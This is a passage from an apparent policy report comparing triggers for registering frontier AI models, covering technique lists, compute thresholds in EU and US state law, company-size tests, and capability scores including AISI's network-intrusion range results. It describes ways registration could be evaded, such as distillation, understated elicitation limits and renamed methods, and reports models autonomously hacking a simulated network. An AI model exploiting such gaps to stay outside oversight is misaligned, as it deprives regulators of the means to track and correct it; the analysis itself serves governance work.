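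The most serious gap is that the registers often miss changes made after a model's first filing. Qian found that they list models by family, so DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 share one entry. Providers are supposed to report changes to the information they filed, but few filed again when they updated their models. A foreign analyst could learn from the register that DeepSeek existed, but not that it had released R1, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025. The registers also omit military systems and models that companies use only internally.

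This may not matter much for China's purposes. A regulator worried about what chatbots tell the public needs to know which companies run them, and can keep in touch with those companies after launch. But if a registry is meant to warn officials about dangerous capabilities, they need the missing updates far more than the meeting minutes.

### The EU's list and what replaced it

An annex to the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act listed three groups of techniques. The first was machine learning, including deep learning. The second was logic and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists. The third was statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (updating probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods.

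The third group was the main reason for the complaint that the draft covered nearly all software. A program that finds the shortest delivery route uses search and optimisation, and a spreadsheet that fits a line to last year's sales uses statistics. Yet the list could become too narrow if developers invented a method that fitted none of the groups. The Commission foresaw this and proposed a power to amend the annex without new legislation, but officials would first have had to notice the new method and agree on how to describe it.

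In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, tried to save the approach by shortening the list. It kept machine learning and the logic and knowledge-based approaches but removed the third group. Legislators later dropped the annex and defined an AI system by its ability to infer instead. Under the Act, an AI system runs on machines with some autonomy, may or may not adapt after release, and uses inference to get from its input to a result, which could be a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of content.

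This definition should last longer because it also covers new methods of inference. But ordinary software also turns inputs into outputs, so someone has to decide when that counts as inference. The Act's preamble refers to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches, so two of the three original groups still help in interpreting the definition.

The Commission published non-binding guidelines on the definition in February 2025 and said in them that no exhaustive list of covered systems is possible. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, simple predictions such as an average of past values, and classical heuristics (rules of thumb that find good solutions without learning from data). A traditional chess program is excluded as a classical heuristic, but an early expert system for medical diagnosis is covered because it reasons from knowledge that doctors have encoded.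 Both programs follow rules that people wrote, so a developer could easily dispute which one its own product resembles.

The guidelines also exclude some systems that use linear or logistic regression, both standard statistical methods, to speed up or approximate established optimisation methods. Many banks use logistic regression to predict loan defaults. A bank would readily list such a tool as a model, but a lawyer might have to study the guidelines to determine whether it is AI.

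Under the final Act, a system's intended use determines whether it goes in the EU database. Meeting the definition is not enough by itself, so these borderline cases matter less for registration than they might seem to.

### A lower threshold for biological data

The broad lists in China and the EU cover many harmless systems. The American order of 2023 used a much narrower technique trigger. It required reports on models trained with more than 10²³ operations "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA and protein sequences, while the general threshold was 10²⁶. Specialised biological models are far smaller than leading chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed them even if they could help someone design a pathogen.

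The kind of data used is part of how a model is built, and the developer knows it before training starts. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* lists being known this early as an advantage of technical inputs in general. It adds that other features of a dataset are harder to measure than its size, but can capture information that size misses.

The word "primarily" is the weak point. The order did not specify whether to measure the share of data by file size, by number of tokens or by the computing spent on it. A more important problem is that the test depends on a proportion, while the danger probably depends more on how much biology the model has learned. Suppose a developer trains a general model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and spends 5 percent of them on biological sequences:

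0.05 × 5 × 10²⁵ = 2.5 × 10²⁴

That is 25 times the lower threshold. The model would still fall outside both tests, because its training total is below 10²⁶ operations and only a twentieth of that training is on biological data. A rule that counted the operations spent on biological data, whatever else the model learned, would cover it.

A rule based on the type of training data would be harder to check, because a data-centre operator's count of operations does not show whether a model was trained on DNA or novels. An official would need the developer's training records. The rule would still cover harmless work, such as a model trained only on crop genomes, though the burden would be small if developers only had to report.

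President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before there was much experience of how the biological threshold worked.

### AI that does AI research

A narrow trigger could also target AI systems that help build other AI systems. If such systems speed up progress, officials may have less time to prepare for each new model. A registry could define this trigger by method or by activity, and the two definitions would cover different systems.

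A method trigger might cover models trained mainly on machine-learning papers and code. It would have the same weakness as the biological threshold, because a general model could be excellent at AI research without specialised training. An activity trigger would cover any system that a company uses to design, run or interpret experiments for building another model. It would apply to a general model as soon as a company used it that way, but not if a company used the same model only to answer customers' emails.

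The 2024 proposal by McKernon and colleagues for a frontier registry includes self-improvement among its high-risk fields. But it would require registration only at release, so a company could use an unreleased model for its own AI research without ever registering it. China's generative AI rules have the same gap because they exclude research and development that does not offer a service to the public.

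California came closer to covering internal use in its frontier AI law of September 2025. Under the law, large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This does not create a register of AI research systems, because the law covers developers based on their size and computing, and the summaries cover catastrophic risk. A developer that saw no such risk in automating its research would have little to report about it.

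An activity trigger needs a lower limit, because programmers already use AI assistants to write the software that trains models. Officials would learn little from a register that listed every assistant. One workable limit would be based on authority, so that a company would report a system once the system could choose and start experiments without a person approving each one. American bank examiners may now classify AI agents in a similar way, partly by how much authority the bank has given them. Officials would find this limit difficult to check, since the activity happens inside the company and no customer sees it. They would depend on internal records and on employees willing to speak up.

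### Renaming, hybrid systems and new methods

Technique triggers allow early registration, because a registry can ask for notice of planned data and methods before there is a model to test. They also don't require anyone to forecast harm, so two officials who disagree about the dangers of AI could still agree that a model learned from protein sequences. An activity trigger gives less advance notice, although a company can report a planned use.

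China has made little use of the advantage, since its original rules let providers file after launch. The biological threshold used it better.

The simplest way for a developer to avoid a list of techniques is to rename its method. The EU's guidelines give a developer a reason to describe its product as a classical heuristic, and an official would have to examine the code to dispute that description. China's functional classes are harder to avoid by renaming because users can see that an app recommends videos, whatever the developer calls the method. A registry can likewise list observable functions where possible and require technical records where it cannot.

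Hybrid systems are a problem for technique lists only under some wordings. A chatbot that searches the web, ranks the results and writes an answer fits three of China's five classes. Any one of them is enough to require registration, so the overlap may produce duplicate filings but leaves no gap. Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and once for business customers. If registration instead depends on what a model is "mainly" or "primarily" trained on, a hybrid model can avoid it.

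New methods are a harder test. China's broad classes can cover them, but classes that broad will often fail to show that a method has changed. Months before ChatGPT appeared, China's 2022 rules already covered algorithms that generate content, so later chatbots fell into an existing class. DeepSeek built R1 from the base version of V3 by using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. That was an important change of method, but both models generate text, and they stayed in the same class and the same entry.

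## Training compute and company size as triggers

With a trigger based on training compute, officials don't have to classify a model's technique. Lawmakers set a threshold for the number of operations used in training, and the rule covers any general-purpose model that exceeds it. The EU and three American states use such thresholds. The states also test the developer's revenue, and some writers want to make company size the main trigger.

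### Why compute can stand in for capability

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and developers measure its errors with a score called the loss. The loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers increase training compute, data and the number of parameters together. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws.

The connection between loss and danger is looser. Models with lower loss can usually do more, but a particular ability may appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10²² operations, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring methods that give no credit for near misses. Capable models are riskier than weak ones, partly because criminals can do more with them and partly because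 more people rely on them. Each step makes compute a less accurate predictor, and Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm.

They still favour compute for practical reasons. It is available before training and easy to calculate. It also tracks the cost of training, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies without a separate exemption.

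None of this shows that a particular number of operations is dangerous. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research shows models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. That figure appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Most of the bill's supporters described the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

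### Counting the operations

A common approximation for the compute needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

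6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This model's training compute is well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but only about a third of the American states' threshold of 10²⁶.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these N should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek reported that V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations with the smaller parameter count, a third of the EU threshold, and 6 × 10²⁵ with the larger, six times the threshold. An official who used the total parameter count would therefore wrongly place the model above the threshold.

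A data-centre operator could also calculate training compute from the number of chips used and how long they run. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. Training the invented model would therefore take 10,000 of these chips about 19 weeks at that speed, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach it.

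Agreeing on which operations to count is harder. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from a broad dataset, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent and other companies might repeat it many times on the same model. The preamble to the EU's AI Act instead counts everything meant to improve the model before release, including generating synthetic data (training text that another model writes). New York counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data.

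Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether a compute count should include operations lost when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, experiments with a technique that brought no improvement, and learning that continues after a model's release. They expect states to answer differently, and developers near a threshold to prefer whichever answer keeps them below it.

Most of these disputes matter only for models close to the threshold. The compute used to train the largest models has been growing about fourfold a year, so a disagreement over 10 percent of the total equals less than a month of growth. Questions about synthetic data matter more because they can involve much larger amounts of compute.

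### The EU's procedure

The AI Act uses training compute only as evidence that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk in the legal sense. A model falls into that category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, an annotated copy of the provision. A company that plans a large training run may therefore have to give notice before the run finishes. The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition.

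A provider that disputes that its model poses systemic risk argues this in the same notification. The developer of the invented model might show, for example, that a poor choice of data had left the model far behind its rivals. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category and all the duties that follow apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its training data, its results on capability tests and its number of users. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new evidence.

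This comes close to a registry, because the notices concern individual models and the public authority that receives them must publish a list. The public has benefited less from it so far. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the news site heise, reports that in September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, though officials may well have known.

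The Commission can act without waiting for notices. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) gives the date as 1 September and the number of companies as more than 30.

### California, New York and Illinois

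SB 53, California's frontier AI law of September 2025, set the pattern for the other states. It covers developers of foundation models (models trained on broad data for many kinds of task) that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. When developers release such a model, they must publish a transparency report covering, among other things, its intended uses and the restrictions on them. "Large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

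Developers post these documents on their own websites. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Large developers must send the office summaries of internal risks every three months unless they agree on another schedule. SB 53 therefore creates no registry. A smaller developer that never has an incident may never file anything with the state, and no official has to compile a list of models from the websites.

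New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The original defined large developers by how much they spent on compute. The amendment replaced this with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also added what MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) calls registration requirements, which California does not have.

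From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The developer must file the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, give its names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

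New York is thus about to have a registry of companies. The law does not require the statement to name any models, but the office decides what else the form must contain and could ask for model names. The office could also compile a partial list of models from the other documents that developers must publish or send, including incident reports due within 72 hours.

New York's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations, so a large company has to be on the list while its model is still in training. McKernon and colleagues would have waited until release.

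The revenue test is the weak point. A new company could raise several billion dollars from investors, train the most capable model in the world and sell nothing. It would still have to publish a transparency report if it released the model, but it would not appear on New York's list until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. It may also have less experience managing dangerous models than established companies.

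The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a thousandth of the revenue at which a company counts as large. The attorney general may be able to seek more. Publicity will probably do more than the fine to make companies file, because anyone can notice when a famous AI developer is missing from a short public list. By contrast, New York's earlier AI rule let companies decide privately that it did not apply to them.

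Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, which keeps the list short. Some cases remain unsettled because the definition counts both "the original training run" and later modifications without saying clearly whether a company that retrains an open model must add the original developer's training compute to its own.

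In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two thresholds and requires large developers to file a similar disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency from January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as registering with the state. From 2028 Illinois will also require an annual audit by an independent third party. All three laws apply to developers elsewhere if people in the state can use their models, so according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* they cover effectively every major frontier developer in the world.

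### Federal proposals

The federal government has had no compute-based reporting rule since President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that a later White House order supported a "minimally burdensome" federal regime and called on the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that policy.

The AI developer Anthropic published a framework for federal legislation in June 2026. The company asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block dangerous releases, with a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, according to Quartz (2026). The EU uses the same threshold, which is a tenth of the one in the state laws. Mills reports that in September, Senators Schatz and Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties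 of up to $250,000 a day for each violation.

Anthropic's chief executive returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which gives an early outline of a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors), and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The speed limits are the hardest to fit to existing triggers because they concern what a company does with its models internally.

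Congress had passed neither the bill nor Anthropic's proposals by the start of December. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

### How many models a threshold covers

By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10²⁵ training operations and two had passed 10²⁶, according to estimates that Kumar and Manning cite in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed the lower threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Their median forecast for the higher threshold is 81.

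They reached these figures by projecting the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They then estimated how much of it would go into training released models and divided that amount among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. That pattern comes from a database that includes only notable models, so the totals may be too low. For the EU, they may be too high because some models will never go on sale there.

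More recent figures are less precise. In its account of the Illinois law, Crowell & Moring counts only "a handful" of models above 10²⁶ and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Growth at a constant annual rate between those two projections would give roughly 55 models in 2028, in the lower part of Kumar and Manning's range.

Numbers like these would be manageable if the register were only a list. China's register of generative AI services already has more than a thousand entries. Such numbers would matter a great deal in the EU, where officials have to read evaluations and incident reports for every model in the category.

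Kumar and Manning therefore also studied a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Set at a tenth of that run's compute, it would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a likely range of 6 to 35. The workload would stay stable without lawmakers having to revise the threshold.

A moving threshold would also exempt models that were no safer than before. If the largest run reached 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁵. A new model like the hypothetical one would then not have to be registered, even if it could help someone make a weapon just as well as a similar model could a year earlier. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret.

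Whether a compute threshold should change over time depends on the purpose of the registry. If officials want early notice of abilities that no model has had before, the threshold should move with the frontier. If they want to know who holds models above a fixed level of danger, it should stay the same or fall as training becomes more efficient. Heim and Koessler would lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but raise it if models above it prove harmless or if society gets better at defending itself.

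### What weakens the proxy

Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given performance. If that compute halves every nine months, a developer could match a hypothetical model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations eighteen months later using 9 × 10²⁴, just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler reply that this happens gradually and that nobody does it to escape regulation. This answers the charge of evasion well, but the later model would still be missing from the register.

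Distillation is quicker. In this technique a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's ability. Suppose the invented model writes 5 trillion tokens to train a student with 30 billion parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the calculation is:

- writing the data: 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴
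- training the student: 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²³

Even if both amounts count, as the AI Act's preamble suggests, the total is less than half the EU threshold. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the teacher do not seem to count under either the EU's rule or New York's. The student will usually be weaker than its teacher, but it may be far more capable than its own training compute would lead one to expect.

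Reinforcement learning has changed how models gain capability. OpenAI used it to train o1, released in September 2024, to reason at length before answering, and the model did much better than earlier ones in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that the smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, although it outperformed many frontier models in both subjects. By 2025, industry observers estimated that 10 to 20 percent of training compute was used after pre-training, and they expected that share to rise.

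Counting those operations, as New York does, solves only part of the problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as multiplying the original training compute by 5 to 20. By those estimates, the invented model could perform like one trained with between 1.8 × 10²⁶ and 7.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the American threshold. But if the improvements took 10 percent more compute, its official total would be only about 4 × 10²⁵.

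Reasoning models also give better answers when they have longer to think, but training compute doesn't include the operations they use while answering. The invented model needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a thousand tokens. A user who let it work through a million tokens on a hard problem would use a thousand times as many and might get a much better answer, with no change in the model's training compute. Groups of models pose a similar problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less compute to train.

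AI that does AI research could make training compute an even less reliable proxy. If a company uses a large model to discover a more efficient design, it may be able to train a successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the successor should count because a model above the threshold helped design it, and how anyone would weigh the AI's contribution against human researchers'.

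### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Heim and Koessler say that a threshold should only pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that capability tests and risk assessments should then decide what safeguards a developer needs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* agrees and adds that regulators need a way to update the threshold. Other measures correspond more closely to risk, but officials cannot get them as early or as easily.

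Taking a closer look at models above the threshold works well against the complaint that thresholds cover too much. A developer with a harmless model above the line files a notice, shows that the model is harmless and avoids further obligations, which is roughly how the EU's rebuttal works. This does not help with models below the line, because nobody examines them. Distilled and reasoning models therefore pose a more serious problem for compute thresholds than the growing number of large models.

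The EU can designate a model in such cases, but the Commission must first learn that the model exists. New York's law gives its office no comparable power over a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The state does at least know about companies that already have one model above that threshold, which is part of the appeal of regulating companies.

### Registering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier AI rules to companies. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They are open to other amounts and to counting only spending on compute.

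Proponents of company-based triggers mainly argue that companies change more slowly than models. A few firms build the most powerful systems, and a legislator with no technical training can keep track of those firms more easily than of how the latest system was trained. A spending threshold also exempts start-ups. American law often regulates banks and insurers at the company level, because their products change quickly and a safe product can become dangerous if the firm is badly run. It regulates drugs one by one, because a maker's later conduct rarely makes a drug riskier once it has left the factory.

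A rule that applies model by model could also miss dangers that have little to do with any particular model. A developer might fail to protect an algorithmic secret that would let a foreign government build powerful models of its own. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Or it might combine two models that are each harmless alone, such as a skilled autonomous agent and a model that can give expert answers about biological weapons.

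Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. But they argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such splits would be obvious with so few developers at the frontier. New York's revenue test already includes a developer's affiliates.

Measuring the spending may be harder than they suggest. Their sample definition covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broad, human-like reasoning. A large software company would have to separate this work from the rest of its AI research, and its accountants would have as much room for interpretation as engineers have when they count operations.

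The more serious objection to a company-size trigger is that it would miss dangerous models from companies that spend little. As methods spread and costs fall, a firm well behind the frontier could build a model that helps people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. They argue, correctly, that the leading companies would still need rules of their own, but that leaves the smaller companies' models unregistered. A compute threshold would also miss such a model if it is small enough, so a registry meant to include these models would need another trigger, such as training data.

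New York's registry will list the companies at work but may not cover their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require each company to report regularly on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its models, and to disclose decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability. Nobody would then have to define what counts as a new model. A company in DeepSeek's position would have had to report R1, whichever registry entry it belonged under, if its spending was high enough and it recognised the gain as large.

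## Measured capability as a trigger

A distilled or reasoning model can stay below a compute threshold and still be among the most capable of its time. A registry could cover such models by testing what they can do, but lawmakers find it easier to name a dangerous ability than to say how to measure it. The 2023 US executive order described its target as models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make chemical weapons. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that nobody can judge whether a model fits that description as certainly as they can count its training operations. The order's interim compute thresholds determined who had to report.

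### From an ability to a pass mark

Suppose officials want developers to register any model that can break into a company's computer network without human help. They first need a way to test for that ability. One option is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Another is a cyber range, which simulates a whole network. This is closer to a real attack but takes much longer to build.

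The rule also needs a pass mark. Models often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the rule has to set the number of attempts as well as the score. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Criminals can keep trying, which is a good reason to allow many attempts and count a single success as a pass.

The result also depends on how hard testers try to draw the ability out, which researchers call elicitation. The UK's AI Security Institute let models use up to 2.5 million tokens on its easier capture-the-flag challenges and up to 50 million on the harder ones. A developer hoping to avoid registration could set a token limit too low for the model to succeed. The rule should therefore set a minimum token limit and specify which tools the model receives. It should also require testers to switch off the model's safeguards,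 since clever users or people who steal the model may get round them. The 2023 order likewise covered a dangerous model even if its developer had added safeguards.

Officials must also choose who runs the test. The developer knows the model best but gains from a low score. An outside tester has less reason to understate the model's capability, but needs access to it before release, and perhaps before the developer's own staff start using it.

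### One score for general capability

Officials could avoid choosing a particular danger by using a general score. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a formula borrowed from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams:

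p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here p is the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model should get right, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half the tasks right. The ARC-AGI benchmark has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 140 should score 25 percent and a model at 150 should score 72 percent. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the known results.

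The scale has no natural zero or maximum. Epoch AI fixed two points on it, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its *FAQ* explains that only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index began, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete.

In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, above the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

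A registry could set a fixed threshold on this scale. The table below applies three possible thresholds to the scores Epoch AI had calculated by 1 September 2026 for models released up to mid-August.

| Line | First model to reach it | Models at or above it | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 41 | 10 |
| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 20 | 8 |
| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 4 | 2 |

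The best score had been rising by 14 points a year, so any fixed threshold soon covers many models. In early August 2025, only GPT-5 had reached 150, and about a year later forty other models had reached it too. Some are versions of the same model, so a registry that grouped them into families would have fewer entries.

The scores are also imprecise near a fixed line at 160. Epoch AI gives each score a 90 percent range, and all four models above the line have ranges that extend below it. Three more models scored below 160 but have ranges that extend above it. A developer could reasonably dispute any of these seven results.

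Scores can change after publication too, because Epoch AI recalculates them all when new results arrive. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, while Epoch AI's November figure was 169. A registration threshold of 168 would have exempted the model at first and covered it later. A registry would need to specify which edition of the index counts and who must calculate it. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic uses its own version with many internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

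Alternatively, the line could stay ten points below the highest score. While GPT-6 Astra led with 169, the line would have been at 159, and a new model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (about 162) would have had to register. Fable 5.2 would then have raised the line to 164, exempting new models of that capability. A moving compute threshold has the same drawback.

A trigger based on the trend would give officials different information. Epoch AI's September trend projected a best score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90 percent range of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range, about five months ahead of the central projection. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the index to detect sudden acceleration, which some researchers expect if AI takes over AI research. A registry could require prompt notice of any model well above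 the trend, even if nobody had yet found a dangerous ability in it.

Changes between versions are easier to see on such a scale than in a list of techniques. DeepSeek's V3 scored 133 and R1 scored 140, and their 90 percent ranges do not overlap. If a registry required a new entry for any version that scored at least five points above its family's previous best, R1 would have needed one.

### What a general score leaves out

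The main argument for a single score is that abilities tend to improve together. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For benchmarks on different subjects, the median was 0.68.

A model can still be unusually good at one dangerous thing. GPT-6 Astra led the general index when Lee compared the models, but was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Cybersecurity hardly affects the general score because the index includes almost no benchmarks for it. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore describes a separate cyber index, with 34 more benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend on an earlier version of the cyber index with about fifteen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. An early version of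 Mythos Preview has a cyber score but no general score, so a registry using only the general index could not have placed it.

Epoch AI also covers smaller models less consistently, as it acknowledged in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, and it needs at least four usable benchmark results to score a model. These smaller models include the distilled models that compute thresholds miss. A regulator could run the benchmarks itself, but it would first have to know which small models to test.

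A high score is also limited evidence of practical ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### The UK's test of network attacks

AISI has a test much closer to the ability in the example above. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security controls and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in.

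Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

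The test conditions helped the models. AISI tested with the cyber safeguards switched off, so the public would not get the same results from GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Testing without safeguards is appropriate for a capability trigger. The other two conditions are more of a problem because they make the task easier than an attack on a well-run company.

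*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security firm Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws but scored almost the same on evasion, 52 percent against Sol's 51. Alert defenders, which Zero Energy lacked, might therefore have stopped some of the attacks that succeeded there.

Even so, the test revealed a change that looked ordinary on the general index. Lee's comparison put GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 and GPT-6 Astra at 166, a gain that had been taking the best models about three and a half months. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

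### How the test bears on OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI calls its thresholds for dangerous capabilities High and Critical. Under its *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

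OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the company's first Critical rating on 1 September, three months before AISI published its results. Some of the evidence came from benchmarks. In expert-led assessments, the model also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. That evidence mainly concerns the first condition. Zero Energy is more relevant to the second, because the models had to find their own way through a whole network. AISI said its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

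Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. Irregular and AISI tested different targets, so both findings may be right. "Hardened" has no agreed meaning, much like "complex" in the American bank guidance, so a registration law that used OpenAI's definition would need to name reference targets or give someone the power to choose them.

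### Capability thresholds in company frameworks and EU law

Other developers have similar thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluator METR, found that twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. The most common thresholds concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. When a model reaches a threshold, the company must usually add protection against theft and misuse. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical.

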